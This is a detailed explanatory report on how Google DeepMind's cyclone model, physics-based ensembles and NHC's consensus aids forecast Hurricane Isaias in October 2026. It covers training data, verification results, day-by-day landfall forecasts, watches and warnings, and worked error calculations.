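A storm's centre is hard for a network to learn because it occupies only one point among a million. The developers therefore turned each position in the storm archive into a smooth patch of values that is highest at the centre. In a live forecast, a tracking program starts from the storm's observed position, follows the patch from step to step, and works out the storm's strength from the values at the grid points around the centre. An earlier version averaged over a wider area, which smoothed the values too much. The developers replaced it in September 2025, and forecasts of strength and especially of wind extent improved.

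In *Nature*, Alet and colleagues compared the cyclone model with a version trained on weather maps alone, using the same tracking program for both. Adding the storm archive to the training data reduced track errors only slightly, and the difference was statistically significant only from about five to seven days ahead. Their new way of reading out the storm's position helped a little at short lead times, mainly because it can place the centre between grid points. The archive and the new read-out helped much more with forecasts of storm strength.

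Most of these models' skill at predicting a storm's path over the first five days comes from forecasting the weather around the storm, which is also how a physics-based model works out where a storm will go. News reports often say that these models forecast a hurricane by comparing it with thousands of earlier ones, which is misleading for the path.

The storm values, such as wind speed, also have no effect on the next weather map, because the model does not feed them back into the network. A referee therefore objected to any suggestion that the model simulates the core of a hurricane, and described the storm values as a diagnosis made from the larger-scale weather.

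### What the model takes from physics-based systems

The network contains no physical equations, but most of its training data came from physics-based models. In the ERA5 training data, the ECMWF model fills gaps in the observations, and ECMWF's operational system produces the later training maps in the same way. Because AI models learn from physics-based ones, Local 10 does not expect conventional models to disappear soon.

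WeatherNext Cyclones also starts every live forecast from ECMWF's analysis. It does no data assimilation of its own, so it would have no starting maps unless ECMWF or a similar centre ran a physics-based model.

The DeepMind model and the European model both started their Isaias forecasts from ECMWF's estimate of current atmospheric conditions. They differed only in how they calculated the future from it.

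The European ensemble takes so long to produce that forecasters usually work with a run that is 12 hours old, according to Alet and colleagues, while a DeepMind run is usually six hours old. Six hours of newer observations can be valuable in forecasting a storm that changes as quickly as Isaias did.

### The version behind GDMI in October 2026

Google had several related models with easily confused names in use by October 2026. GDMI, the track that National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasters used, was most likely the mean of 50 members of WeatherNext Cyclones. The center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, updated on 1 June 2026, defines GDMI as the mean of 50 DeepMind members on a 28 km grid and lists the same training data as the *Nature* paper. Neither NHC nor Google seems to have announced a change between June and October.

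The program makes 64 members for this ensemble, 16 from each of the four networks, and keeps 50. It can also make 960 more and keep 1,000 of the resulting 1,024. The larger ensemble shows the range of outcomes in more detail, but it comes from the same four networks and is not a different model.

Google launched WeatherNext 3, a newer system, on 31 August 2026, according to its *Release notes*. The system takes in live satellite images, starts a new forecast every hour and produces some of its output on a grid as fine as 5 km. Its experimental ensemble also has 64 members. In September, Lowry showed its tracks for two Pacific storms on Weather Lab, Google's public forecast site, and called the system experimental. According to an undated Google guide, WeatherNext 3 is among the site's general weather maps, and the cyclone tracks there come from WeatherNext Cyclones.

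The choice of version probably made little difference for Isaias. After landfall, Lowry reported that all the current DeepMind versions had scored almost the same on the storm's track.

### The test on the storms of 2023 and 2024

Alet and colleagues tested the cyclone model on storms from 2023 and 2024. For each test year, they retrained it on data through the end of the previous year, so the training data included none of the test storms. They then measured the track error of the ensemble mean, using the rules of NHC's own annual checks. A forecast counted only if the storm was tropical or subtropical at that time and every model in the comparison still predicted that it existed.

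Google DeepMind's model was compared with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and single run, GEFS, GenCast and several regional hurricane models, including NOAA's HAFS. In the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, it had a smaller average track error than every physics-based model in the comparison at all lead times up to five days.

The table compares the gain with earlier progress in physics-based models. The strength comparisons use HWRF, the regional hurricane model that NOAA ran before HAFS. For each pair of forecasts, the table shows how much farther ahead the better one reached before its average error grew to a set size.

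| Comparison | Error level | Gain in lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Track: European ensemble, 2015–2024 against 2005–2014 | 300 km | about 22 hours |
| Track: DeepMind model against European ensemble, 2023–2024 | 300 km | 27 hours |
| Strength: HWRF, 2019–2024 against 2009–2014 | 15 knots | about 31 hours |
| Strength: DeepMind model against HWRF, 2023–2024 | 15 knots | 40 hours |

The 27-hour gain in track forecasts is equivalent to reducing the error at the same lead time by about 100 km (54 nautical miles), roughly two-thirds of the distance from Destin to Mobile. Google DeepMind says the gain makes its three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

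The comparison with the European ensemble is fairly strong evidence because both forecasts are ensemble means. The comparison with HAFS is less even because HAFS produces a single forecast, which lacks the benefit of averaging. The developers acknowledged this but pointed out that forecasters compare ensemble means with single runs in practice.

The comparison with the global models in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific also included far fewer forecasts at long lead times, with 720 one-day forecasts but only 103 five-day forecasts. Many of the forecasts were for the same storms, and a model that misjudges a storm in the morning will often misjudge it again in the evening. To allow for this, the developers repeatedly drew random sets of whole storms rather than single forecasts and checked whether the advantage remained.

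One referee was also concerned that counting only the storms that every model predicted can favour a cautious model that misses many storms but does well on the rest. This matters less for Isaias, since both kinds of ensemble gave a decent chance of a storm more than a week ahead.

The paper lists NHC as the affiliation of four of its authors, so the study was not independent of the model's main users. But the same referee had separately evaluated the live forecasts Google published, and found that they predicted strength and rapid strengthening better than existing models did.

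### The forecast for Isaias and the case for trusting it

By 5 October, a day before the depression formed, the DeepMind ensemble forecast a stronger storm and an earlier landfall than the European ensemble did. It kept forecasting an eastern landfall afterwards, and three days ahead it predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, according to Lowry.

The three parts of this forecast are consistent with one another, as are the opposite errors of the physics-based models. The path and the strength both came from the same sequence of weather maps. The program's figure for maximum wind has no effect on the next map, so the forecast of high winds did not cause the forecast of an eastern path.

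The most direct reason to trust the forecast beforehand was the model's skill at predicting the weather around a storm. For 2023, Alet and colleagues compared the model with the European physics-based ensemble across many combinations of quantity, height and lead time. Its scores were better for 99% of the combinations and about 11% better on average. It could forecast the weather about 26 hours farther ahead with the same accuracy. The dispute over Isaias was largely about how a ridge and a trough would steer the storm, and the model is best at forecasting such large features.

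For most of the 2025 season, forecasters did not know how much weight to give the new model, as the hurricane specialist Norcross pointed out in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*. By October 2026 they had results from all of that season and most of the next, and the model's track forecasts had been the most accurate in both.

The DeepMind model could still be wrong about Isaias. Its 27-hour gain was an average, and Alet and colleagues found a few cases in which their model was much worse than the European ensemble. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, said that traditional models had performed better in some cases in 2025. Judging by the models' past performance, the eastern forecast was more likely to be right on 6 October, but forecasters still had good reason to include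 Louisiana among the possible landfall locations.

### The objection: no physical explanation, and few rare storms to learn from

Lowry told Meszaros that AI models can seem like a "black box" because forecasters do not know why a forecast is right or wrong. The DeepMind model produces maps of wind and pressure, so meteorologists can see where it places the ridge. But researchers cannot investigate why it places the ridge there by changing one physical process, as they can in a physics-based model, because none of the network's 180 million weights represents a process such as heating by thunderstorms.

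Google DeepMind calls it an open research question how the model can forecast storms so accurately on such a coarse grid. The model also has known faults. Its humidity maps sometimes show faint honeycomb patterns that match the mesh inside the network. During development, one of the trained networks produced unstable forecasts, and the team replaced it.

Forecasters can accept a model like this while it keeps performing well on ordinary storms, but it might fail without warning on an unusual one. The training score is an average over the whole globe and nearly forty years of mostly unremarkable weather, so a network can score well while predicting the rarest storms badly. The ensemble members would not necessarily reveal the problem, because they all come from networks trained on the same data and could agree closely on a wrong answer. Having 1,000 members helps to estimate the chance of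 outcomes to which the network gives a low probability, but none of them will show an outcome that the network has never learned to produce.

The developers' main reply is that the model has worked in real time. In the *Peer Review File*, they contrast it with earlier AI models that researchers had tested only on past weather, and note that its live forecasts had already influenced NHC's. They and NHC's forecasters also point to Hurricane Melissa, an extreme storm that struck Jamaica in October 2025. The model gave early and useful guidance on both the storm's path and its rapid strengthening.

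In their 2025 paper, Alet and colleagues also tested forecasts of the most extreme winds and temperatures, the top 0.01% for the place and time of year. Their model did as well as GenCast on temperature and better on wind. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because GenCast is also a neural network and could have the same weakness. Google released the code and weights in August 2026, so outside researchers can now look for such failures.

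Forecasters instead use several models together. Hogsett said in the National Weather Service interview that AI and physics-based models are more useful together because they make different types of errors. He expected a more complete explanation in a few years of why AI models produce the results they do. NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that the agency uses a blend of the best models because every storm poses different challenges. By June 2026, one of NHC's standard blends, a plain average of the available tracks from up to six models, included GDMI alongside five physics-based forecasts.

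A blend of models protects against the failure of one model, but it also pulls the forecast off track when that model is right and the others share an error. A plain average of five western tracks and one eastern track stays in the west. Forecasters then have to decide whether to trust the outlier, which is hard when they cannot check how the model produced it.

For Isaias, the objection applied more to strength than to path. The record-warm water and very rapid strengthening were unusual, but a ridge near the Bahamas and a trough over Texas are common in autumn, and the network had decades of such patterns to learn from. This fits what Brennan told Meszaros, that the DeepMind model predicted the path of Isaias best but NHC's own blended forecast predicted its strength better.

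## What each forecast said, day by day

Isaias came ashore at 8:30 p.m. Central time on Friday 9 October. The hours in the table are hours before that landfall, and each entry gives the forecast's predicted place and time of landfall. The DeepMind column covers both the whole ensemble, which most meteorologists wrote about, and GDMI, the adjusted ensemble mean that NHC forecasters used.

| Forecast time (Central) | Hours to landfall | GFS | ECMWF model | DeepMind | HCCA | Official forecast |
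|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Oct, 1 a.m. | 116 | not documented | Place not documented; later than DeepMind | Place not documented; earlier than ECMWF | not documented | No track yet |
| 6 Oct, 4 p.m. | 77 | not documented | not documented | "Central Gulf Coast" (7 a.m. run); Friday night or Saturday | not documented | Near the Mississippi–Alabama border; Friday |
| 7 Oct, 10 a.m. | 59 | not documented | not documented | GDMI east of the official track; time not documented | East of the official track; time not documented | Near the Alabama–Florida line; late Friday or early Saturday |
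| 7 Oct, 7 p.m. | 50 | not documented | not documented | Mobile Bay to Panama City; Friday night | not documented | not documented |
| 8 Oct, 4 a.m. | 41 | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | Near Gulf Shores, Alabama; about 9:30 p.m. Friday |
| 9 Oct, 9:30 a.m. | 11 | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | Place not documented; Friday night |

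The GFS and ECMWF columns are nearly empty because forecasters writing at the time usually described the physics-based models as a group. After the storm, Lowry also wrote that the models as a group had forecast a late landfall near Louisiana or coastal Mississippi, but gave no dates for individual runs.

### 5 October: a difference in speed

NHC had no track forecast on Monday morning because no depression had formed. Truchelut reported that NHC gave the disturbance a 30% chance of developing within two days and a 70% chance within seven. Hernandez, who had looked at the GFS and European forecasts, wrote that it was far too early to give an exact track.

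Truchelut's map, based on the 1 a.m. runs, showed a faster storm in the DeepMind ensemble and a slower one in the European ensemble. He gave one warning that covered both, rather than two landfall forecasts, and asked people from Louisiana to the Florida Panhandle to watch for a storm between Friday and Sunday.

The AI models' forecasts had changed a good deal by then. Truchelut wrote that late in the previous week they had moved away from showing the storm develop, then towards a stronger storm over the weekend.

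### 6 October: the first official track

In its first advisory, at 4 p.m. on Tuesday, the National Hurricane Center expected the depression to pass north of the Yucatán Peninsula on Thursday and approach the northern Gulf coast on Friday, which was the right day. The physics-based ensembles were at least 24 hours too slow, which would have meant an arrival on Saturday evening at the earliest, so the official forecast's timing was closer to the DeepMind model's from the beginning.

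The official forecast was less accurate about location. According to a Louisiana Radio Network headline that day, it put landfall near the Mississippi–Alabama border, about 110 miles west of the actual landfall. Gallinaro (2026) followed up for the network the next day in *Tropical Storm Isaias predicted to avoid Louisiana*.

Forecasters also gave the public a much wider range. Klos (2026) reported in *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf* that NHC expected a Category 2 landfall somewhere between New Orleans and Panama City Beach, about 250 miles apart. This was probably the width of the forecast cone, the area around NHC's predicted track that the storm's centre stays inside about two times in three. Klos added that the ensembles still differed, and advised people as far east as Florida's Big Bend, where the Panhandle meets the peninsula, to watch for changes.

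That afternoon, Lanza published a map of the DeepMind model's 7 a.m. run. In the caption, he described a track "toward the central Gulf Coast", and he expected the storm to approach land on Friday night or Saturday. He himself focused on the coast from Biloxi to Destin.

He mostly discussed the storm's strength. The standard DeepMind ensemble gave about a 90% chance of a hurricane and a 45% chance of a major hurricane (Category 3 or above). In the 1,000-member version, 55% of members reached major hurricane strength at some point, but only 22% were still that strong at landfall. So the model was already forecasting that Isaias would probably peak over the Gulf and weaken before reaching the coast, as it did.

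### 7 October: the official track moves east

NHC moved its track east at 10 a.m. Central (11 a.m. Eastern) on Wednesday. It now forecast landfall near the Alabama–Florida line late on Friday night or early on Saturday, according to Gallinaro. That was about 50 miles east of the Mississippi–Alabama border, where it had forecast landfall less than a day earlier. Phil Grigsby, a National Weather Service meteorologist, told Gallinaro that the trough coming in from Texas would help push the storm away from Louisiana.

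EconoTimes, citing NHC's discussion, reported that the new official track still lay west of both GDMI and HCCA. If the official track reached the coast near the state line, GDMI's track, farther east, probably reached it in Florida. This is the earliest evidence that GDMI itself forecast a Panhandle landfall, 59 hours ahead, but it is inferred from two news reports. The inference is also uncertain because two tracks can lie far apart over the Gulf and come closer together at the coast.

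That evening Lanza gave landfall ranges of Biloxi to Destin for the regional "tropical models" and Mobile Bay to Panama City for Google's. On a map, each range is about 140 miles wide, and Google's is about 50 miles farther east. Destin, the eastern end of the regional models' range, was a little east of the middle of Google's. Two days before landfall, the regional models' forecasts and the DeepMind model's were therefore much closer together than accounts contrasting Louisiana with Florida suggest. The GFS and the European model may still have forecast a landfall farther west.

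Lanza also wrote that the storm would probably be moving north at 15 to 18 mph by landfall, close to the 19 mph NHC later reported. He warned that the track could still change by the next day, because average errors at that range were "still fairly meaningful."

Google's model also forecast a stronger storm than it had on Tuesday. The 1,000-member ensemble gave about a 75% chance that Isaias would peak as a major hurricane, and the standard ensemble gave 50 to 60%. About a quarter of members showed a major hurricane at landfall, and roughly half showed a Category 1 hurricane or a tropical storm. Isaias came ashore as a Category 2 hurricane, between those two groups.

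### 8 October: a forecast for coastal Alabama

By 4 a.m. on Thursday the National Hurricane Center was leaning on GDMI and HCCA, and its track was almost the same as six hours earlier. The published positions show where that track met the coast. NHC expected the centre to be at 28.4° north, 87.6° west at 1 p.m. on Friday, and at 31.0° north on the same longitude, already inland, twelve hours later. At that longitude the coast is at about 30.25° north, near Gulf Shores, Alabama. If the storm moved at a steady speed between the two positions, it would reach the coast after:

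12 × (30.25 − 28.4) / (31.0 − 28.4) ≈ 8.5 hours

That gives a landfall at about 9:30 p.m. on Friday, an hour after the real one and about 65 miles west of it.

Even though NHC was relying on GDMI and HCCA, it forecast a landfall in Alabama. Gulf Shores is near the middle of the range that Lanza had given for the tropical models the evening before, and near the western end of the range for Google's model. GDMI may have moved west overnight, or NHC may have given the two aids more weight but kept its track between them and the western models. The second explanation is more likely because the forecaster, Papin, wrote that the guidance had not changed appreciably since the previous cycle. But a cycle is only six hours, and he did not give GDMI's landfall point.

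Papin said the physics-based and AI models still differed on how far left or right the storm would track, but did not mention a difference in speed. The models may have disagreed less about timing by then.

That afternoon, *Hurricane Isaias Barrels Toward Gulf Coast East of Louisiana* (Ferrell, 2026) reported that forecasters still expected landfall anywhere between the Mississippi coast and the Florida Panhandle, late on Friday or early on Saturday. In the evening, a day before landfall, *Isaias heads for a landfall Friday night* (The Eyewall, 2026) narrowed this to the coast between Mobile and Fort Walton Beach. The centre crossed the coast near Destin, just beyond the eastern end of that range.

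### 9 October: the last morning

On Friday morning Lowry expected landfall that night. By then forecasters were more concerned about the storm's strength than its path. The 1,000-member DeepMind ensemble predicted that the storm would stay at or near its peak strength until the last few hours before landfall. HAFS also predicted that it would not weaken until it was near the coast.

Lowry advised people in low-lying coastal areas, above all from Pensacola to Destin, to consider moving to higher ground.

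### How HCCA combines its models

HCCA, developed under NOAA's Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program (HFIP), uses past forecasts to weight each model and correct its usual error.

The calculation needs a training set, in which each model's past forecasts are paired with what the storms actually did. For each lead time, a program finds the weights that would have made the blend's squared errors as small as possible. The basic formula is:

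F = Ō + a₁(F₁ − F̄₁) + a₂(F₂ − F̄₂) + …

F is the blended forecast, and Ō is the average observed value for the storms in the training set. F₁ is the first model's current forecast, F̄₁ is its average forecast in the training set, and a₁ is its weight. The other terms are defined the same way for the other models.

Take an invented case with two models and a forecast of how far east a storm will move in 48 hours. Storms in the training set moved 100 nautical miles east on average, but the first model had forecast an average of 70 and the second 85. Both usually kept storms too far west. They now forecast 130 and 150 nautical miles, and their weights are 0.4 and 0.6:

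100 + 0.4 × (130 − 70) + 0.6 × (150 − 85) = 163 nautical miles

The plain average is 140. The corrected blend is farther east than either model, because it allows for the error they usually share.

The correction works only if the models make their usual errors. If both happen to be right this time, it makes a good forecast worse. The weights can also be unreliable when two models nearly always agree, because their past forecasts give little reason to prefer one to the other.

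### Whether HCCA and GDMI were independent

Whether HCCA included GDMI in October 2026 is not documented. In June, Local 10 described corrected consensus models as blends of the best physics-based models and contrasted them with the AI models that had beaten them in 2025. That suggests HCCA did not include GDMI during the 2025 season, but NHC could have added it afterwards. By June, NHC had already added GDMI to one of its plain averages.

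HCCA and GDMI both lay east of the official track on 7 October. If GDMI was one of HCCA's inputs, it may be part of the reason HCCA lay east. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence for a more easterly track, because NHC would to some extent have been counting the same forecast twice.

If HCCA contained only physics-based models, its position would have had to come from giving more weight to the more easterly of those models, or from correcting a westward error they had made before, as in the invented case. NHC would then have had support for an eastern track without Google's model, because weighting or correcting the physics-based forecasts would have been enough to produce one.

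### Why NHC relied on these two aids

Papin said NHC chose between the models based on their record that year. He described the ridge and the trough that would steer Isaias, but he did not argue that the physics-based models had misplaced either one. A forecaster could choose on that basis without knowing why the models disagreed.

The National Hurricane Center had used the same two forecast aids, HCCA and GDMI, for other storms in 2026. Its track for Iselle, a tropical storm in the eastern Pacific, was also closest to those two aids and was near the middle of the available forecasts. For Isaias, GDMI was among the eastern tracks and many physics-based models were to the west, so relying on the two aids meant favoring one group of forecasts over the other.

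NHC changed its track gradually, as it usually does. On the morning of 7 October it moved the track towards the two aids but stopped short of them. At 10 p.m. Central it was still giving them greater weight, according to EconoTimes, and by 4 a.m. the track had barely moved again. Stopping short would have reduced the error if the western models had been right, but it left the official forecast landfall too far west on 8 October.

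NHC relied on the same aids to forecast the storm's strength. Papin's wind forecast was at the higher end of the guidance, close to HCCA and GDMI. It had Isaias just below major hurricane strength early on Friday.

### Was the DeepMind model right from the start?

Meszaros reported for NPR on 26 October that the DeepMind model had been right from the start. The forecasts published at the time support that claim better for the storm's timing than for its location.

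On 5 October, the DeepMind model already put the storm ahead of where the European model put it. Lowry reported that, more than three days before landfall, the DeepMind model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. Three days before landfall was the evening of Tuesday 6 October, so those forecasts came from runs on or before that day.

There is less evidence on where the forecasts placed landfall. Truchelut's comparison of 5 October gave no landfall point for the DeepMind ensemble. Lanza's "central Gulf Coast" on 6 October is hard to interpret, because forecasters use the term loosely. The National Hurricane Center's advisory that afternoon used it for the coast from southeastern Louisiana to the Florida Panhandle, which includes Destin. But Lanza's headline distinguished the central Gulf coast from the eastern, so a reader would probably have taken "central" to mean around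 Mississippi or Alabama. The first published forecasts that clearly favour the Panhandle are from 7 October, and Google's range that evening still began at Mobile Bay.

Lowry gave a broader summary than NPR, saying that the AI models leaned towards Alabama or the Panhandle and that DeepMind's came closest. This does not contradict Meszaros, because Lowry was describing several AI models, and the Alabama forecasts may have come from the European and American ones. But saying that DeepMind's model came closest is a weaker claim than saying it was right from the start, and Lowry did not say how close the early runs were.

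The claim is plausible if the forecast started with the first advisory on 6 October. It is less plausible if the forecast started a week earlier, when forecasters first saw signs of a storm, because the AI models then moved away from predicting that one would form. Truchelut did not say whether DeepMind's model was one of them.

The press covered the eastern forecasts before the landfall on 9 October. Lowry's post links to a CNN story from 8 October on Google's model and Isaias. For each storm, NHC keeps a file called the a-deck, which lists the tracks its forecasting aids produced in each cycle. GDMI's tracks from 6 October would show whether the model already had Isaias heading for the Panhandle.

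### How far the watches and warnings reached

NHC issues a watch when dangerous conditions are possible and a warning when it expects them. For a hurricane, it normally issues the watch 48 hours before tropical-storm-force winds could arrive, and the warning 36 hours before. The storm's expected speed therefore determines when people are told to prepare.

| Time (Central) | Hours to landfall | Watches and warnings |
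|---|---|---|
| 6 Oct, 4 p.m. | 77 | None |
| 7 Oct, 10 a.m. | 59 | First watches for wind and storm surge |
| 7 Oct, 10 p.m. | 47 | NHC issuing warnings |
| 8 Oct, 4 a.m. | 41 | Hurricane warning from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the Bay–Gulf county line, Florida; storm surge warning from the mouth of the Mississippi River to Steinhatchee, Florida |

EconoTimes reported that the stronger and faster forecasts on the eastern side of the guidance led NHC to issue the first watches. By a rough calculation, planning for the faster storm gave the coast about a day more to prepare. If strong winds reach the coast ten hours before the centre, the 48-hour rule puts the watch for a Friday evening landfall on Wednesday morning, which is when NHC issued it. For a landfall a day later, as in the physics-based ensembles, the watch would not have been due until Thursday morning.

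On 7 October, NHC issued a tropical storm watch and a storm surge watch for Plaquemines, St. Bernard and Orleans parishes and a corner of St. Tammany, according to Gallinaro. These watches show that, with 59 hours to go, NHC thought the southeastern parishes might get strong winds and high water but did not consider hurricane conditions likely enough there for a hurricane watch.

By 4 a.m. on 8 October, the hurricane warning extended from about 75 miles west of the official landfall point at Gulf Shores to 135 miles east of it. Destin was well inside the warning area, and Biloxi was just beyond its western end. Some earlier physics-based forecasts had put landfall in Mississippi, and on much of that coast the centre would have come ashore outside the warning area. But the National Hurricane Center still expected hurricane-force winds in parts of southern Mississippi, southern Alabama and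 the Panhandle.

The storm surge warning was longer, about 350 miles in a straight line, and it did include the mouth of the Mississippi. It extended twice as far east of Gulf Shores as west of it.

These distances reflect more than doubt about the track. Even with a perfect track forecast, NHC would have to warn a long stretch of coast, because a hurricane's damaging winds extend many miles from its centre. The eastern side also needs more warning than the western, because the wind there pushes water towards the land as the storm comes north. Some of the extra length to the east was therefore for the surge and not because NHC thought the track might shift that way, though it also helped when the track did shift.

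The surge forecast rose as the storm approached. On the evening of 7 October, Lanza reported a forecast peak of 5 to 7 feet above ground near and east of the landfall point. By Friday morning, NHC had raised it to 6 to 9 feet from the Alabama–Florida line to just east of Destin, according to Lowry. That stretch is about 70 miles long, and the centre came ashore near its eastern end. Officials had ordered evacuations for most coastal zones in the western Panhandle on Thursday, while the official track still pointed to Alabama.

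## How large the errors were in place and time

The fullest comparison of the Isaias forecasts so far comes from HurriLab, a weather company in Wilmington, North Carolina. Lowry published its preliminary results on 16 October, a week after landfall. HurriLab scored the ensembles on their forecasts of the storm's path, and the scores fell into three groups.

| Group | Ensemble | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
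| Best | DeepMind model, all current versions | AI | Very good scores at every lead time |
| Middle | AIFS ENS (ECMWF) | AI | Far better than IFS ENS |
| Middle | AIGEFS (US National Weather Service) | AI | Behind AIFS ENS but far better than GEFS |
| Worst | IFS ENS and GEFS | Physics-based | Track errors more than double the five-year average |

ECMWF launched AIFS ENS in July 2025. The US weather service launched AIGEFS that December, so 2026 was its first hurricane season. According to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, AIGEFS uses GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, which NOAA trained further on its own analyses. iHeart's *Q&A* (2026) reports that AIGEFS has 31 members, the same number as GEFS, and needs 9% as much computing power.

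### Who made the comparison

Wallace Hogsett founded HurriLab in June 2026. Until then he was the science and operations officer at the National Hurricane Center, where his job was to bring new research into daily forecasting, according to the center's *Wallace Hogsett, Ph.D* (2026). He writes in *About HurriLab* that he led the integration of an AI forecast model at NOAA. He co-wrote the *Nature* paper on the DeepMind model.

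He therefore had a professional stake in the model that came first, and his company sells hurricane analysis. But his academic research was on physics-based numerical modelling of hurricanes. Anyone with the same tracks could also repeat the scoring, which makes a biased result easier to detect.

A more serious limitation is that the published results cover only global ensembles, leaving out HCCA, the regional hurricane model HAFS and the official forecast. Two days before landfall, the regional models' landfall range already reached Destin, so HurriLab's ranking doesn't show that every physics-based model failed. It also doesn't show whether the DeepMind model beat NHC's forecasters on this storm.

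Lowry does not say whether HurriLab scored every ensemble on the same set of runs. NHC's annual *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares models only on identical sets, because a model with no forecasts for the hardest cases would otherwise look better than it was. Leaving out ensemble members that contain no storm could have a similar effect. The GFS predicted that Isaias would form about two days later than it did, so some GEFS members may have had no storm to score in the early runs. If HurriLab left those members out, GEFS did even worse than its score suggests.

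### The fair energy score

HurriLab ranked the ensembles by their fair energy score, in which lower is better. Lowry gives no formula, but the standard one for N members at positions x₁ to x_N, with the storm's actual centre at y, is:

fair energy score = (1/N) Σ |xₙ − y| − [1 / (2N(N − 1))] Σ |xₙ − xₘ|

This score is the members' average distance from the storm, minus half their average distance from each other. It has the same form as the fair CRPS that Google DeepMind used in training, but it uses distances on a map instead of differences between two numbers.

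The table applies it to four invented ensembles. Each has three members, which put landfall at or west of the true point.

| Miles west of the true landfall | Average distance from the truth | Half the average distance between members | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 100, 110 | 100 | 6.7 | 93.3 |
| 0, 100, 200 | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 0, 90, 180 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

An ensemble with landfalls 90, 100 and 110 miles too far west has the same mean error as one with landfalls 0, 100 and 200 miles too far west. The first scores almost three times as badly because its members all cluster around the wrong place and none predicts a landfall near the true point.

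Lowry says the score depends on both track error and how closely the members agree. Agreement improves the score only if the members agree on roughly the right place. A large ensemble that covers the coast evenly from 100 miles west of the true landfall to 100 miles east of it scores about 17, while one that evenly covers only 10 miles on either side scores about 2.

The forecasts in the last two rows have the same score but would be very different to act on. At 30, 30, 30, the ensemble narrowly misses and shows no uncertainty. At 0, 90, 180, it includes the right place, but officials would have to consider 180 miles of coast. This ambiguity matters little for the DeepMind model, because a large ensemble scores near zero only if its members are close to both the right place and each other. It matters more for AIFS ENS and AIGEFS, which may have been farther off than the DeepMind model, more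 spread out, or both.

The "fair" part of the score adjusts for ensemble size. Without this adjustment, the average distance between members would include each member's zero distance from itself, making a small ensemble look less spread out than it is. For a 31-member ensemble such as GEFS, this would reduce the second term by about 3%, which would change the score by about 2 miles if that term were 60 miles. Differences in ensemble size therefore cannot explain the wide gaps that HurriLab found.

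The score may favour the DeepMind model because its developers trained it on a similar formula, which led it to produce a realistic spread. But a realistic spread is useful to forecasters, and the physics-based ensembles also did badly on plain track error, which ignores spread.

### Track errors more than double the average

HurriLab, NHC and McNoldy do not seem to have published track errors for Isaias in nautical miles at each lead time, nor does James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiles running totals for the season. The best available figure is from Lowry, who said the physics-based ensembles' errors were more than double the five-year average.

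He doesn't say whose average he means. It is most likely NHC's average for its official forecasts, because the agency publishes that every year. The table shows that average for 2020 to 2024, from Cangialosi and colleagues, and twice that average. The last column counts the official Isaias forecasts that NHC can check at each lead time, assuming that the storm is classed as a tropical cyclone from 1800 UTC on 6 October to 0600 UTC on 10 October.

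| Lead time | Average official error (nautical miles) | Twice the average | Isaias forecasts to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 34 | 69 | 11 |
| 36 hours | 46 | 92 | 9 |
| 48 hours | 59 | 117 | 7 |
| 72 hours | 90 | 180 | 3 |
| 96 hours | 129 | 257 | 0 |

On this reading, the physics-based ensembles were typically more than 117 nautical miles off at two days and more than 180 at three. If Lowry meant the models' own averages, the errors were probably larger, because these models are usually less accurate than NHC's forecasts. In 2025, the GEFS mean was off by 100 nautical miles at three days in the Atlantic, compared with 81 for the official forecasts of the same storms.

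The counts are small because Isaias reached land soon after it formed. Only three official three-day forecasts can be checked, and they probably share the same errors because they were issued within twelve hours of each other. HurriLab may have had more forecasts to check, since an ensemble can predict a storm's position before the storm forms.

Even a good model can make large errors when a storm is hard to forecast. NHC allows for this over a season by comparing its errors with those of CLIPER5, a simple formula that uses only the storm's recent motion and the usual behaviour of past storms. Cangialosi and colleagues caution that this comparison is less useful for a single storm. For Isaias, a better comparison is with the AI ensembles, which forecast the same storm in the same week and did far better. Difficulty alone therefore does not explain the physics-based ensembles' errors.

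### The official forecast at the moment of landfall

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes its forecast positions, so the official forecast can be checked directly. The calculation below uses the positions from the forecast issued at 0900 UTC on 8 October, in *Hurricane Isaias Forecast Discussion* (2026), and is not an NHC result.

That forecast had the centre moving north along 87.6° west, from 28.4° to 31.0° north in the twelve hours after 1800 UTC on 9 October. Isaias came ashore 7.5 hours into that period, when the forecast latitude was:

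28.4 + (7.5 / 12) × (31.0 − 28.4) ≈ 30.0° north

The actual position was 30.4° north, 86.5° west, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Public Advisory Update* (2026). A degree of latitude is 60 nautical miles. A degree of longitude is shorter away from the equator, by a factor equal to the cosine of the latitude. Before rounding, the forecast latitude is 30.025°, so the storm was this far from its forecast position:

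North: (30.4 − 30.025) × 60 ≈ 22 nautical miles

East: (87.6 − 86.5) × 60 × cos 30.2° ≈ 57 nautical miles

Track error: √(22² + 57²) ≈ 61 nautical miles

NHC gives positions to a tenth of a degree, so rounding could change the result by several nautical miles.

Isaias was moving on a heading of 10 degrees, slightly east of north. Measured along and across that heading, the forecast position was 52 nautical miles too far west and 32 behind the storm, or two hours at the storm's speed of about 17 knots. Landfall on the forecast track would have been only about one hour late, partly because that track came ashore at Gulf Shores, where the coast is farther south than at Destin.

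On the morning of 9 October, the forecast position was nearly 20 nautical miles too far north. NHC placed the centre 240 miles south of Pensacola, or at about 26.9° north, while the forecast latitude for that time was about 27.2°. Over the next 13 hours, Isaias moved north at an average of 16 knots, compared with 13 knots in the forecast. The forecast therefore had landfall too late because it underestimated how much Isaias would speed up on its last day.

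NHC counts lead time from 0600 UTC, which makes it 43.5 hours for this forecast. The average error for 2020 to 2024 was 45.8 nautical miles at 36 hours and 58.7 at 48 hours. Interpolating between them gives about 54 nautical miles at 43.5 hours, so this forecast was slightly worse than average.

NHC draws its forecast cone from circles that contain two-thirds of its errors over the previous five years. For 2026, the radius at 43.5 hours is about 57 nautical miles. This forecast's error was slightly larger, which puts it just inside the worst third. On the map, the landfall point was almost exactly on the edge of the cone.

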